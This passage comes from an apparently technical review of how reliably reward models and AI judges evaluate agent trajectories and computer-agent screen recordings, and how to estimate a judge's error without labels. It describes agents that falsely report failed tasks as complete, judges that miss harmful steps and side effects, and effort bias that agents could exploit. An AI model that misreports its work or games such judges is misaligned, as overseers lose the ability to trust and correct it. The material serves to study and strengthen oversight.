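| RRM-32B | Generative | 75.2% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted | 84.6% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 83.9% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 69.7% | 84.8% | 68.5% |

The best judge of each type has an average score within 4 points of the others, so the type of judge matters less than the task. Some of what chat-trained reward models learn clearly transfers to trajectories, but even the best of them is wrong on about three pairs in ten. They do relatively well on error recovery, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the trajectory contains explicit error messages.

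On refusals, all six models that output scores were between 49% and 59% accurate, which is indistinguishable from guessing with only 51 pairs. GPT-5 did far better, but the labels may have favoured it because its close relative, GPT-5.1, helped produce them. GPT-5 showed no such advantage on hard multi-turn plans, where it did no better than chance.

### The effect of length

Accuracy was highest on trajectories of medium length and fell on longer ones.

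| Turns | Prompted judges | Score-giving models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

On the longest trajectories, the score-giving models lost almost all their advantage over guessing. When length was measured in tokens (words or word fragments) instead, accuracy was fairly stable up to 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges fell below chance. The prompted judges declined most steeply by this measure. Wang and colleagues think this is because a prompted judge reads both trajectories at once, which doubles its input.

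The drop beyond 32,000 tokens is probably based on very few pairs. No trajectory in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens, so only a pair of unusually long ones can exceed 32,000 combined. Even in the category with the longest trajectories, pairs average about 13,000 tokens in total.

Length also varies with the type of task. Trajectories for requests that no tool can help with average 2 turns, while hard multi-turn plans average 21. A cleaner experiment would add the same harmless steps to both trajectories in a pair, so that only the length changed. Until someone does this, the results are a reason to test a judge at the lengths it will score, but they don't establish a safe maximum length.

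### Which mistakes the judges miss

When a task needed no tools, judges often preferred an agent that called them anyway over one that answered directly. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias". Zou and colleagues found a similar preference for more informative answers in judges of image questions. An agent trained against a judge with effort bias could raise its score by making pointless calls.

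Weaker judges also failed to track changes to the user's request. For example, if a user asks for a hotel under $200 and later lowers the limit to $120, such a judge may favour an agent that books a $180 room, because every tool call succeeded.

After a tool error, judges tended to reward any retry, even one that couldn't work. In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent tries to draw a blue rectangle, and the drawing tool rejects the colour because it lacks a transparency value. In the preferred trajectory, the agent adds the value and finishes the picture. In the other, the agent fixes a similar error but then keeps repeating the same request for an image file, which comes back empty each time.

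The errors on refusals matter most for oversight. Judges ranked excuses such as "I lack tools" above refusals on grounds of harm, and they often missed a harmful step that followed many helpful ones. In one example, an agent helps hospital staff with several software problems. The user then asks for a script to switch off a badge check on the hospital's tablets, and the agent supplies it in the rejected trajectory. A judge that rewards all the earlier help may rank this trajectory above one that ends in a refusal.

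Some wrong verdicts are minor because the two replies being compared are very close. In one pair, a user asks about a coming storm, but the agent's only tools search for wallpaper. Both replies wrongly offer to check the weather with other tools. They differ mainly in that the rejected reply also asks which weather site the user prefers.

To check whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts usefulness, Wang and colleagues had judges choose among four attempts by Qwen3-32B on a newer version of BFCL. A random choice scored 49.3%, and a perfect judge would have scored 61.5%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a chat-trained reward model, scored 52.1%, about a quarter of the possible improvement, and Qwen-Plus, a prompted judge, scored 55.1%, about half.

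### A judge that transfers better than the agent

A reward model trained on one agent task can help with others. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of experience either to fine-tune an agent or to train a reward model that picks the best of the agent's five attempts, and compared the results. The tasks were text simulations of online shopping, household chores and science experiments. The table shows the change in score, in points.

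| Trained on | What they trained | Shopping | Household | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Agent | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
| Shopping | Reward model | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| Household | Agent | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
| Household | Reward model | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| Science | Agent | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |
| Science | Reward model | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

On tasks outside its training, the fine-tuned agent lost 33 points on average, while the reward model gained 4. Three of the reward model's six transfers clearly helped, and the other three made little difference or did slight harm.

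Xia and colleagues then trained a reward model on all three tasks and tested it on six new ones. With the original, untuned agent, it improved the results on five. The score for answering questions with tools rose from 76.1% to 82.1%, for example, but the score on a set of planning games fell from 37.7% to 33.3%. The reward model also raised the average score of a much stronger agent, Llama-3-70B, from 62.4% to 74.9% across all nine tasks, although the reward model's training data came from an agent with 8 billion parameters.

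A reward model may transfer better than a fine-tuned agent because it doesn't have to produce the actions. Fine-tuning makes an agent more likely to repeat the actions in its training data, so after training on household chores, it might try to "take" a product in a simulated shop that accepts only searches and clicks. A reward model only has to recognise which of the available attempts is making progress, and signs such as repeated failures may look similar in both settings.

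A test with reworded instructions fits this explanation. AgentGym, an agent trained on the household task, had a success rate of 61.9% on the original version. When Xia and colleagues changed "go to" to "move to", its success rate fell to 49.2%, and another rewording reduced it to 29.1%. The untuned agent with the reward model started lower, at 54.5%, but stayed above 48% under every rewording.

Both comparisons favour the reward model, however well it scores attempts. Even with useless scores, it would pick an average attempt from an agent that still works, whereas a badly tuned agent may make no good attempts. The rewording test also favours it because the agent it guided had never learned the old wording. The losses in the table are therefore small partly because a reward model that only chooses among five attempts can do little damage.

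The experiment also doesn't test transfer from chat, because the main reward model was trained without human preferences. The agent explored many continuations of each task in the simulators, and the reward model learned to predict the average final score from each point. It had little effect outside agent tasks. When it chose among answers to two sets of math problems and one set of programming problems, the scores changed by −2.0, +0.8 and +0.6 points. The simpler reading is that its training did not help on these problems, though Xia and colleagues take the results as a sign that it had learned general reasoning.

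With the agent's written reasoning and the simulator's responses removed from its input, the reward model still achieved almost two thirds of its original improvement across the nine tasks, which suggests that it relies mostly on the list of actions. The actions alone may be enough to pick a promising attempt at a household chore, but an overseer has to notice when a response changes what the agent should do next, for instance when a tool reports that a file is the only copy and the agent deletes it anyway. Xia and colleagues used the reward model only to select attempts, so their results don't show whether its scores would remain useful if an agent trained against them. They also don't show whether a similar judge could work from screens instead of text.

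## Judging web and computer agents from their recorded screens

A computer agent uses the same windows, buttons and forms as a person. The observations in its trajectory are normally screenshots, one per step. The right verdict depends on the state in which the agent leaves the system, and the recording shows only part of that state. Judging a single tool call, by contrast, mostly involves checking text against a request.

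*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the surface state, which appears on the screen, from the latent state, such as files, settings and background processes. In one task from *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of desktop agents, the agent has to compress an image to under 600 KB in GIMP, an image editor. It succeeds, but the file size is part of the latent state and no screenshot shows it. As with the caption that left out the colour of the kayaker's jacket, a better-trained judge wouldn't help, though anyone with access to the computer could look up the file size in seconds.

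### Precision and recall on web tasks

For *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 recorded runs by web agents built on four language models. They noted whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. The study then compared the verdicts of 12 judges with these labels.

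Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes, so the study also reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeeded, and a judge accepts 50 runs, including 35 of the successes. Its precision is 35/50, or 70%, and its recall is 35/40, or 87.5%.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
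|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, with summaries of each change | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge had a precision above 69.8%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The original benchmarks' rules for checking each task accepted fewer failures but rejected 44% of the successes.

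These errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded 42.3% of the time and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. Their success rates were 50.0% and 52.6% according to the GPT-4o judge, and 25.6% and 29.5% according to the rules. Both methods ranked the agents in the wrong order, even though the judge was too lenient and the rules were too strict.

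Judges often accepted a failed run because the agent had described it as a success. In one example, the user asks for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opens an item from the first row but writes that it is the right one, and a judge without the screenshot accepts the claim. In another, the user asks the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only puts it in the cart, but the judge's explanation describes a completed purchase.

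### Warnings of side effects

Lù and colleagues also asked the judges to flag side effects. They varied what they gave a GPT-4o mini judge in addition to the agent's actions and reasoning.

| Additional input | Warnings that were right | Side effects caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 76.4% |
| Final page as text | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| Final screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| Both | 6.5% | 31.9% |

About 93 of every 100 side-effect warnings from the judge were false alarms. The published recall figures are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) having side effects. If that count is right, random warnings would have been correct 6.5% of the time, hardly worse than the judge's roughly 7%.

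The same judge's success verdicts were much more useful, with a precision of 61% to 65% and a recall of 74% to 86%. That may be enough for a rough estimate of an agent's success rate, especially if people check a sample and correct for the judge's leniency. But these figures are weak evidence of the judge's value for oversight, which requires noticing the particular run in which the agent did something it shouldn't have. An agent that buys the requested product and three others may still count as successful. The judge missed two thirds of the side effects when it had the screenshot, and a person would have had to review more than ten warnings for each real one when it didn't.

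GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and newer judges may do better. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge that searches for side effects in a separate pass, because criteria written before a run can't cover everything that might go wrong. In one example, a user asks an agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also adds the part to the cart. The main tests of this judge measure its agreement with people about success and the quality of the agent's work, but not how many side effects the separate pass catches or how many false alarms it raises.

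### Newer judges of recorded screens

Judges of task success have improved since AgentRewardBench. *CUARewardBench* contains 272 desktop runs, about half of them successful. The best single judge, GLM-4.5V, had a precision of 82.9% and was right on 80.1% of runs. Requiring three combinations of model and prompt to agree before accepting or rejecting a run raised precision to 89.8%, but the published figures imply that this left about a third of the runs without a verdict.

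Rosset and colleagues reduced false acceptances further with their Universal Verifier. It first writes criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the run with and without the screenshots, because a difference between the two scores can reveal a false claim by the agent. The table compares the verifier with two older judges on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators.

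| Judge | Model | Failures accepted, in-house | Successes rejected, in-house | Failures accepted, outside | Successes rejected, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

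Much of the fall in accepted failures on the in-house runs came from using a newer model, which also made the older judges reject more successes. The Universal Verifier had the lowest rate of accepted failures and a moderate rate of rejected successes, but its precision on the outside runs was only about 62%. The published figures imply that only 17 of those 106 runs succeeded, so failures made up almost four in ten of the runs it accepted, even though it accepted only 8% of all failures.

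*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs across websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. On a subset of 284 hard runs, the best judge scored just under 70% and the average judge 52%. Human annotators had initially disagreed on most of these hard runs. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard subset, which implies about 97% on the remaining runs. A strong judge therefore makes most of its mistakes on runs that people also find difficult.

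*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of six judging methods and five models on 931 runs by phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. It was highest when Gemini 3 Flash used a simple method that shows the judge 48 screenshots from throughout the run. GPT-5-mini was 90.8% accurate with the same method, but 83.8% accurate when it saw only the final screenshot.

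Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were successful runs judged as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 errors were failed runs judged as successes. Those runs had often failed because the agent ignored a condition such as "nearest" or completed only part of the task.

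A judge's precision may matter when its verdicts are the reward for training an agent. On the tasks that Wang, Gu and colleagues used for training, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both 88.8% accurate, but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen2.5-VL 80.2%. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 reached a success rate of 42.6% at its best, against 39.9% for the one trained with Qwen2.5-VL. This is weak evidence that precision helps, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. A rule-based checker produced a better agent than any judge, at 54.6%, but it had an advantage because it also scored the finished agents.

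A judge trained on one kind of screen may not work on another. *CUARewardBench* tested a 7-billion-parameter judge that its developers had trained on 860 runs in the Chrome browser. Across ten categories of desktop software, it was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model before that training. Wang, Gu and colleagues likewise found that a judge trained on web runs did worse on phones than every other judge they tested.

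Hidden state seems to explain few of the errors in these benchmarks. Of 53 mistakes by GLM-4.5V, *CUARewardBench* attributes 19 to faulty reasoning and 16 to misread screenshots, but only one, the GIMP task, to missing information. On phones, changes that the screenshots didn't show explained 7 of GPT-5-mini's 48 shared errors. But these counts can miss errors if people labelled the runs from the same recordings. If an agent fails to save a document but the screen looks normal, the annotator and the judge may both call the run a success, and the benchmark then counts the judge's verdict as correct.

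### Judges that inspect the system

Some newer judges can check the system themselves. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *AJ-Bench* on 516 runs that involved web research, files and databases, or office software. For the last two kinds of task, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the judge explore it with tools. They scored judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

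Giving judges tools to access the system raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains varied widely by task, with GPT-5-mini improving by 31 points on presentation slides but by less than 2 on one type of database. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepts every run gets an F1 of about 67 when half the runs succeed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so tools didn't always make up for a weaker model's lower ability.

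Cui and colleagues use their inspecting judge to argue that checking a task is easier than doing it, which is the assumption behind training reward models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark, but reached 83.1% accuracy as the judge. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a judge that accepted all of that agent's runs would be right 55.9% of the time. Still, the judge did much better than that and needed fewer steps than the agent. It looks at the recording first and explores the computer only if the recording isn't enough to decide.

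VeriCUA has stricter rules about evidence. It first explores the system to find where an application keeps its data, then turns the request into a list of requirements and looks for evidence on each. An agent's statement that it has finished can suggest where to look but never counts as proof. One reading of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but rejecting one takes two separate checks. If the evidence doesn't settle a requirement, the judge can abstain.

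In one Android task, the user asks for one video, but the agent records three clips and reports that it is done. A judge that receives only the final screenshot accepts the run, and so does a checking script that a language model wrote for the task. VeriCUA interprets "one video" as exactly one new video, and compares the phone's storage with its state before the run so that older videos don't count. It finds three new clips in the media store, the phone's index of photos and videos, and rejects the claim. A judge with the whole recording might also have caught this mistake, because the agent had to make each clip separately. In another case, the agent queues media in the right order, but the screenshot judge and the checking script both reject the run, and only the app's playback database confirms that it succeeded.

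Sun, Yu and colleagues ran all three methods on Gemini 3 Flash and tested them on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). The table counts abstentions as rejections.

| Test | Method | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 79.3% | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 77.8% | 84.8% | 16.9% |
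| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 87.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 68.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 70.6% | 78.1% | 25.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 42.9% | 60.0% | 24.8% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 50.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 77.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of completion. It abstained on 18% to 30% of runs and was right on 89% to 95% of the rest. However, a judge that sees only the final screenshot is a weak baseline, given how much extra screenshots helped on phones.

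Most of the advantage seems to come from access to the stored data. When VeriCUA could inspect only the phone's screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs. Adding access to files and databases raised this to 82%, and it accepted no more failed runs than before. On OSReward, where it had only recordings, VeriCUA scored 87.2% and a single call to the same model scored 87.0%, although VeriCUA scored 13 points higher on the hard subset.

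This kind of checking has limits as oversight. VeriCUA starts only after the agent has finished, when the agent may already have sent an email or made a payment. It also needs a system whose internal data the developer can access. On the phone it had full access to every app's storage, but no developer can read an outside shop's order database. It checks only what its requirements specify, so it can miss an unrequested change elsewhere on the machine.

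### Errors in the reference labels

All these results compare a judge with labels that are sometimes wrong. Test scripts tend to reject valid solutions. In one WebArena task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the script accepts only the park's name on its own.

Sun, Yu and colleagues found that errors in the official script's labels had made their judge, VeriCUA, look worse. Of the 28 OSWorld runs that VeriCUA seemed to have wrongly accepted, about 18 were successes that the script had marked as failures. Correcting those labels would raise VeriCUA's precision from 80% to about 93%. That figure is probably too high, because it corrects only labels that counted against VeriCUA. VeriCUA and the script may both have wrongly accepted other runs, and correcting those labels would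 lower the precision.

Human labels have errors too. Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one agent's WebArena runs, and the two experts agreed on whether the agent succeeded 89.3% of the time. If both made mistakes equally often and independently, each was wrong on about 6% of runs. But their mistakes may not be independent, because a misleading statement by the agent could convince both experts of the same wrong label and raise the agreement rate.

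Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs checked, the share of all runs labelled successful that this recheck would judge failures could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. One annotator did the recheck and followed different guidelines from the experts, so some of the 8 may reflect a different standard rather than a mistake.

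Standards for success differ between studies. Sun, Cheng and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or verify it through the system. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which allows an agent to round $5.95 to $6 but not to buy a warranty nobody requested. A judge that follows one of these standards perfectly can still lose points when graded by the other.

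People's labels can also change when they read a judge's reasoning. The outside annotators in the Universal Verifier study first labelled each run without seeing the judge's verdict, then reconsidered after reading its verdict and explanation. They changed 16.6% of their labels for success, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One annotator had initially given credit to an agent that found a list of neighbourhood maps but never passed it on to the user. In cases like this, the judge pointed out a real mistake. But a confident explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong, and the experiment did not test deliberately wrong explanations to measure this. Labels given before people see the verdict are therefore safer for measuring a judge's accuracy.

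Label errors limit how precisely anyone can know a judge's accuracy. If 6% of the labels are wrong and a judge agrees with 90% of all the labels, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 84%, if it repeated every one of the labellers' mistakes, to 96%, if it avoided them all. A perfect judge would score only 94%, while one that had learned the labellers' mistakes could score 100%.

The best judges of phone agents may already be close to this limit. The top one matched 90.9% of the final labels, while pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. A lead of a point or two on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one judge is more accurate than another. To find out, people would have to recheck runs with access to the system's final state. They should include a random sample of runs where the judge and the label agree, because any mistakes the two share would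 be among those.

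## Estimating a judge's error without labels in the new modality

Reliable labels for screenshots, speech or agent runs are expensive, but unlabelled examples cost almost nothing once a system is in use. A developer can run the judge on thousands of them and record its verdicts and confidence. Several methods estimate the judge's accuracy from these records, using labelled comparisons only from the source modality.

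No method for estimating a judge's error without labels works for every kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the available data and the developer's assumptions determine a model's accuracy on the target distribution only if they also determine how the correct labels there depend on the input.

Suppose a judge accepts a web agent's run whenever the run ends on a confirmation page. In the source, half of the runs succeed, and 90% of the successes and 40% of the failures end on such a page, so the judge's error is 25%. In the target, the share of runs that end on a confirmation page drops from 65% to 50%. Two explanations fit the unlabelled target runs perfectly. If successes and failures each end on a confirmation page as often as before but successes are rarer, the agent's success rate is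 now 20% and the judge's error is 34%. If runs with and without a confirmation page succeed at the same rates as before, the judge's error is 22.5%.

### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate of a judge's accuracy is its average confidence, so a judge with 80% average confidence is estimated to be 80% accurate. This is correct only if the judge's overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the new modality. The text reward model that scored 38.9% on VL-RewardBench would have appeared better than chance by this estimate, because its confidence in a verdict is never below 50%.

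A variant starts from the source accuracy and subtracts any drop in average confidence. For the DeBERTa judge of translated summaries, confidence fell by only 1 point, so the variant would have predicted an accuracy of about 71%, but the actual accuracy was 65.7%.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence. Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 held-out essay pairs. The developer sorts the verdicts by confidence and finds the threshold that 800 of them exceed, say 66%. If the judge's confidence is above 66% on 700 of 1,000 pairs in the new modality, its estimated accuracy there is 70%. The method assumes that the share of verdicts above the threshold still equals the judge's accuracy in the new modality, but those verdicts don't have to be the correct ones. For a judge with two possible verdicts, temperature scaling changes the threshold and the confidences together, so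 it doesn't change the estimate.

On new photographs collected to imitate the ImageNet image dataset, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points. The errors were larger on four datasets that contained new kinds of object within the familiar categories, averaging 7 to 18 points. Using average confidence as the estimate gave average errors of 22 to 30 points on the same datasets.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared such methods across 11 image datasets. For models without domain-adversarial training, thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points in those cases. Average confidence did so in 88% of cases, by an average of 11.8 points. The overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell.

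This pattern makes sense because confidence depends on the features the judge learned to use, while accuracy depends on whether those features still indicate the better answer. Blurring an image weakens the features, so confidence and accuracy tend to fall together. But if a judge learned to prefer detailed answers and the details are often invented in the new modality, its accuracy falls while its confidence stays high. The threshold is set to make the estimate exact on the source data, but confidence and accuracy can diverge more under a larger shift.

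Garg and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that uses one reliable feature and one shortcut. They prove that their method estimates the classifier's accuracy correctly no matter how often the shortcut works in the target. But if the target contains fewer clear-cut examples, the method overestimates accuracy even in this simple setting.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two models on the same data with different random seeds and use their rate of disagreement on the target as an estimate of their error. If the judges have only two possible verdicts, they agree whenever both are wrong about a pair, so they disagree only where exactly one is wrong. When their error rates are equal, their disagreement rate matches that error rate only if each shares exactly half of its mistakes with the other.

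Suppose each judge is wrong on 30% of the target pairs, and both are wrong on 25%. They disagree on 5% + 5% = 10% of pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 90% when it is really 70%. In the worst case, both have learned to prefer longer answers and people in the new setting always prefer shorter ones. The judges then agree on every pair and are always wrong. A large shift makes shared errors more likely because a shortcut that both judges learned from the same comparisons can stop working. On the four datasets with new kinds of object, this estimate was off by 21 to 30 points.

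*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement between models to estimate target accuracy, without assuming that the two are equal. It plots each pair of models' agreement on the source against their agreement on the target. For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line. When they do, individual models' source and target accuracies fall close to almost the same line. The developer can therefore fit the line without target labels and use it to estimate a judge's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

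The line appears after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A source accuracy of 90% becomes 1.28. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2, the target value is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2 = 0.82, which converts back to an accuracy of about 79%. A more precise version also uses the judge's agreement with the other models and needs at least three models. These models can be checkpoints saved from one training run, but the estimates are then slightly worse.

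The estimate's average error was about 2 points or less on seven of the eight shifts where the line was a good fit, and 3.9 points on the eighth. It was about 5 points for tissue images from new hospitals and photographs from new wildlife cameras, where the data were widely scattered around the line. The developer can check for this scatter without labels, and wide scatter is a reason not to rely on the estimate.

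A good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, however. In the earlier example of a voice assistant reading written recipes aloud, if people's preferences reverse on 40% of pairs but the judges receive the same text as before, the judges still agree with each other exactly as often. The points lie on a perfect line, and a judge with 90% source accuracy gets an estimate of 90%. Its real accuracy is 58% if its mistakes are spread evenly across the reversed and unreversed pairs.

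### The disagreement bound

Rosenfeld and Garg aim for an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. Their method trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the judge on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(judge, critic) = disagreement on target − disagreement on source

If we could replace the critic with the correct verdicts, "disagreement" would simply mean error, and Δ would be exactly how much the judge's error increases between source and target. The correct target verdicts are unknown, so the method uses the critic with the largest discrepancy it can find. The bound is

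target error ≤ source error + Δ(judge, critic) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target samples, and δ is the accepted chance that random sampling makes the bound fail.

Suppose a judge's source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source pairs and 30% of target pairs. The discrepancy is 28 points. With 5,000 samples from each distribution and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 3.9 points, so the bound on target error is 10 + 28 + 3.9, or about 42%. The judge should be right on at least 58% of the target pairs. With 500 target samples, the sampling term would be 6.5 points.

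The bound assumes that the correct verdicts have no larger discrepancy with the judge than the critic does. Here, that means the judge's true error rises by no more than 28 points. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They believe it because a simple rule using a network's learned features can often label the target well. If every simple rule that fits the source would also give the judge a low target error, they think it more likely that the error is low than that the correct rule is very complicated.

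This bound can be informative where the HΔH-divergence is not, because it compares the judge only with critics that are a linear layer on the judge's frozen features or outputs, while the HΔH-divergence covers every pair of models in a class. The discrepancy is large only if a critic can closely match the judge on essays and contradict it on screenshots, which takes more than being able to recognise a screenshot.

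In tests without domain-adversarial training, the bound held for 98.9% of shifts when the critic used only the classifier's outputs, and for all of them when it used the full features. This reliability made the bounds less precise. They differed from the true error by 15 points on average with outputs and 28 with features, compared with 6.7 for thresholded confidence.

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that the bound could fail for models trained with domain-adversarial methods. These methods make source and target features hard to distinguish, but a critic with a large discrepancy could be used to distinguish them. The training therefore keeps the discrepancy small even if the judge's error is large. With such models, the output-based bound held only 75% of the time. Judges whose encoders map pictures close to words could have a similar problem, although nobody has shown this for reward models.

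The recipe example also breaks the assumption. The text has the same distribution in both settings, so every critic disagrees with the judge equally often in both, and the discrepancy is zero. Apart from the sampling term, the bound stays at the source error while the true error rises by 32 points.

### Critics that miss the largest discrepancy

A critic can also give too low a bound because its training fails to find the largest discrepancy. The number of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the critic's weights, so training can't maximise it directly, and researchers minimise a smooth loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising the usual losses can leave the discrepancy below its maximum, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. The resulting bound looks tighter, but the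 judge's true error may exceed it.

The problem affects inputs that occur in both settings but are somewhat more common in the target. Suppose a judge gives ratings from 1 to 10, and one input is 1.5 times as common in the target as in the source. The critic increases the discrepancy by disagreeing with the judge on that input, but Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is lowest when the critic agrees.

The fix is a new disagreement loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic assigns to the judge's verdict. It penalises agreement without favouring any particular alternative. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. At the strictest settings, however, bounds from both losses failed more often than their stated probability, perhaps partly because some of the models had domain-adversarial training.

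The flaw exists only when the judge has more than two possible verdicts, such as when it can also declare a tie or give a rating. If the judge must choose A or B, the old and new losses are equivalent.

### Applying the bound to a pairwise judge

Rosenfeld and Garg, and Marchant and colleagues, tested these error bounds only on image classifiers, so their success rates may not carry over to reward models. Applying the method to a pairwise judge would involve these steps:

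1. Collect several thousand unlabelled pairs from the new system's actual use, and hold out human comparisons from the source.
2. Record the judge's verdicts on both sets, with the order of the answers shuffled.
3. Train the critic as an ordinary reward model. On source pairs, its labels are the judge's verdicts. On target pairs, they are the opposite of the judge's verdicts.
4. Measure the two disagreement rates on pairs left out of the critic's training, and calculate the bound.

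The critic's design needs more care than in image classification. Rosenfeld and Garg got their tightest bounds by giving the critic only the classifier's outputs, but a reward model's output for a pair is a single score difference. A linear critic that treats the two answers symmetrically can only copy all of the judge's verdicts or reverse them all. Its discrepancy is zero either way, so the bound would be little more than the source error, no matter how badly the judge did on the target.

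The critic therefore needs the judge's internal features, but these create the opposite risk. If the critic receives the features of both answers together, it can copy the judge on text and always choose A when there is a picture. Because the answers are shuffled, this contradicts the judge on about half of the target pairs, which pushes the bound above 50% for any judge. To prevent this, the critic can score each answer separately with the same linear layer. A feature that only indicates the presence of a picture then adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out.

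Even a valid bound on the judge's error may not be useful. With two possible verdicts, a bound of 50% or more doesn't show that the judge beats guessing, and the bounds based on full features were loose. Before relying on the method, a developer should try it on a modality shift that already has human labels. For example, a valid bound for the text reward model on VL-RewardBench would have to be at least 61%.

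### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can look for the individual pairs on which the judge is least reliable, instead of estimating one error rate for the whole target. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send such pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons before giving a verdict. Their reward model has 8 billion parameters, reads both answers together and was trained on 6,766 text comparisons.

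Their uncertainty score measures how far a pair is from the training data in the reward model's internal features. The reward model's last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical method that becomes less certain away from the examples it has seen. After training, one more pass over the data records which combinations of features the training pairs covered. The uncertainty of a new pair is

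u = √(1 + c φᵀΣφ)

where φ is the pair's list of features, c is a constant, and the matrix Σ has small values for well-covered combinations and large values for rare ones. A familiar pair has a u close to 1. The model divides its preference score by u, so a score of 2 gives 88% confidence when u is 1 but 81% when u is 1.4.

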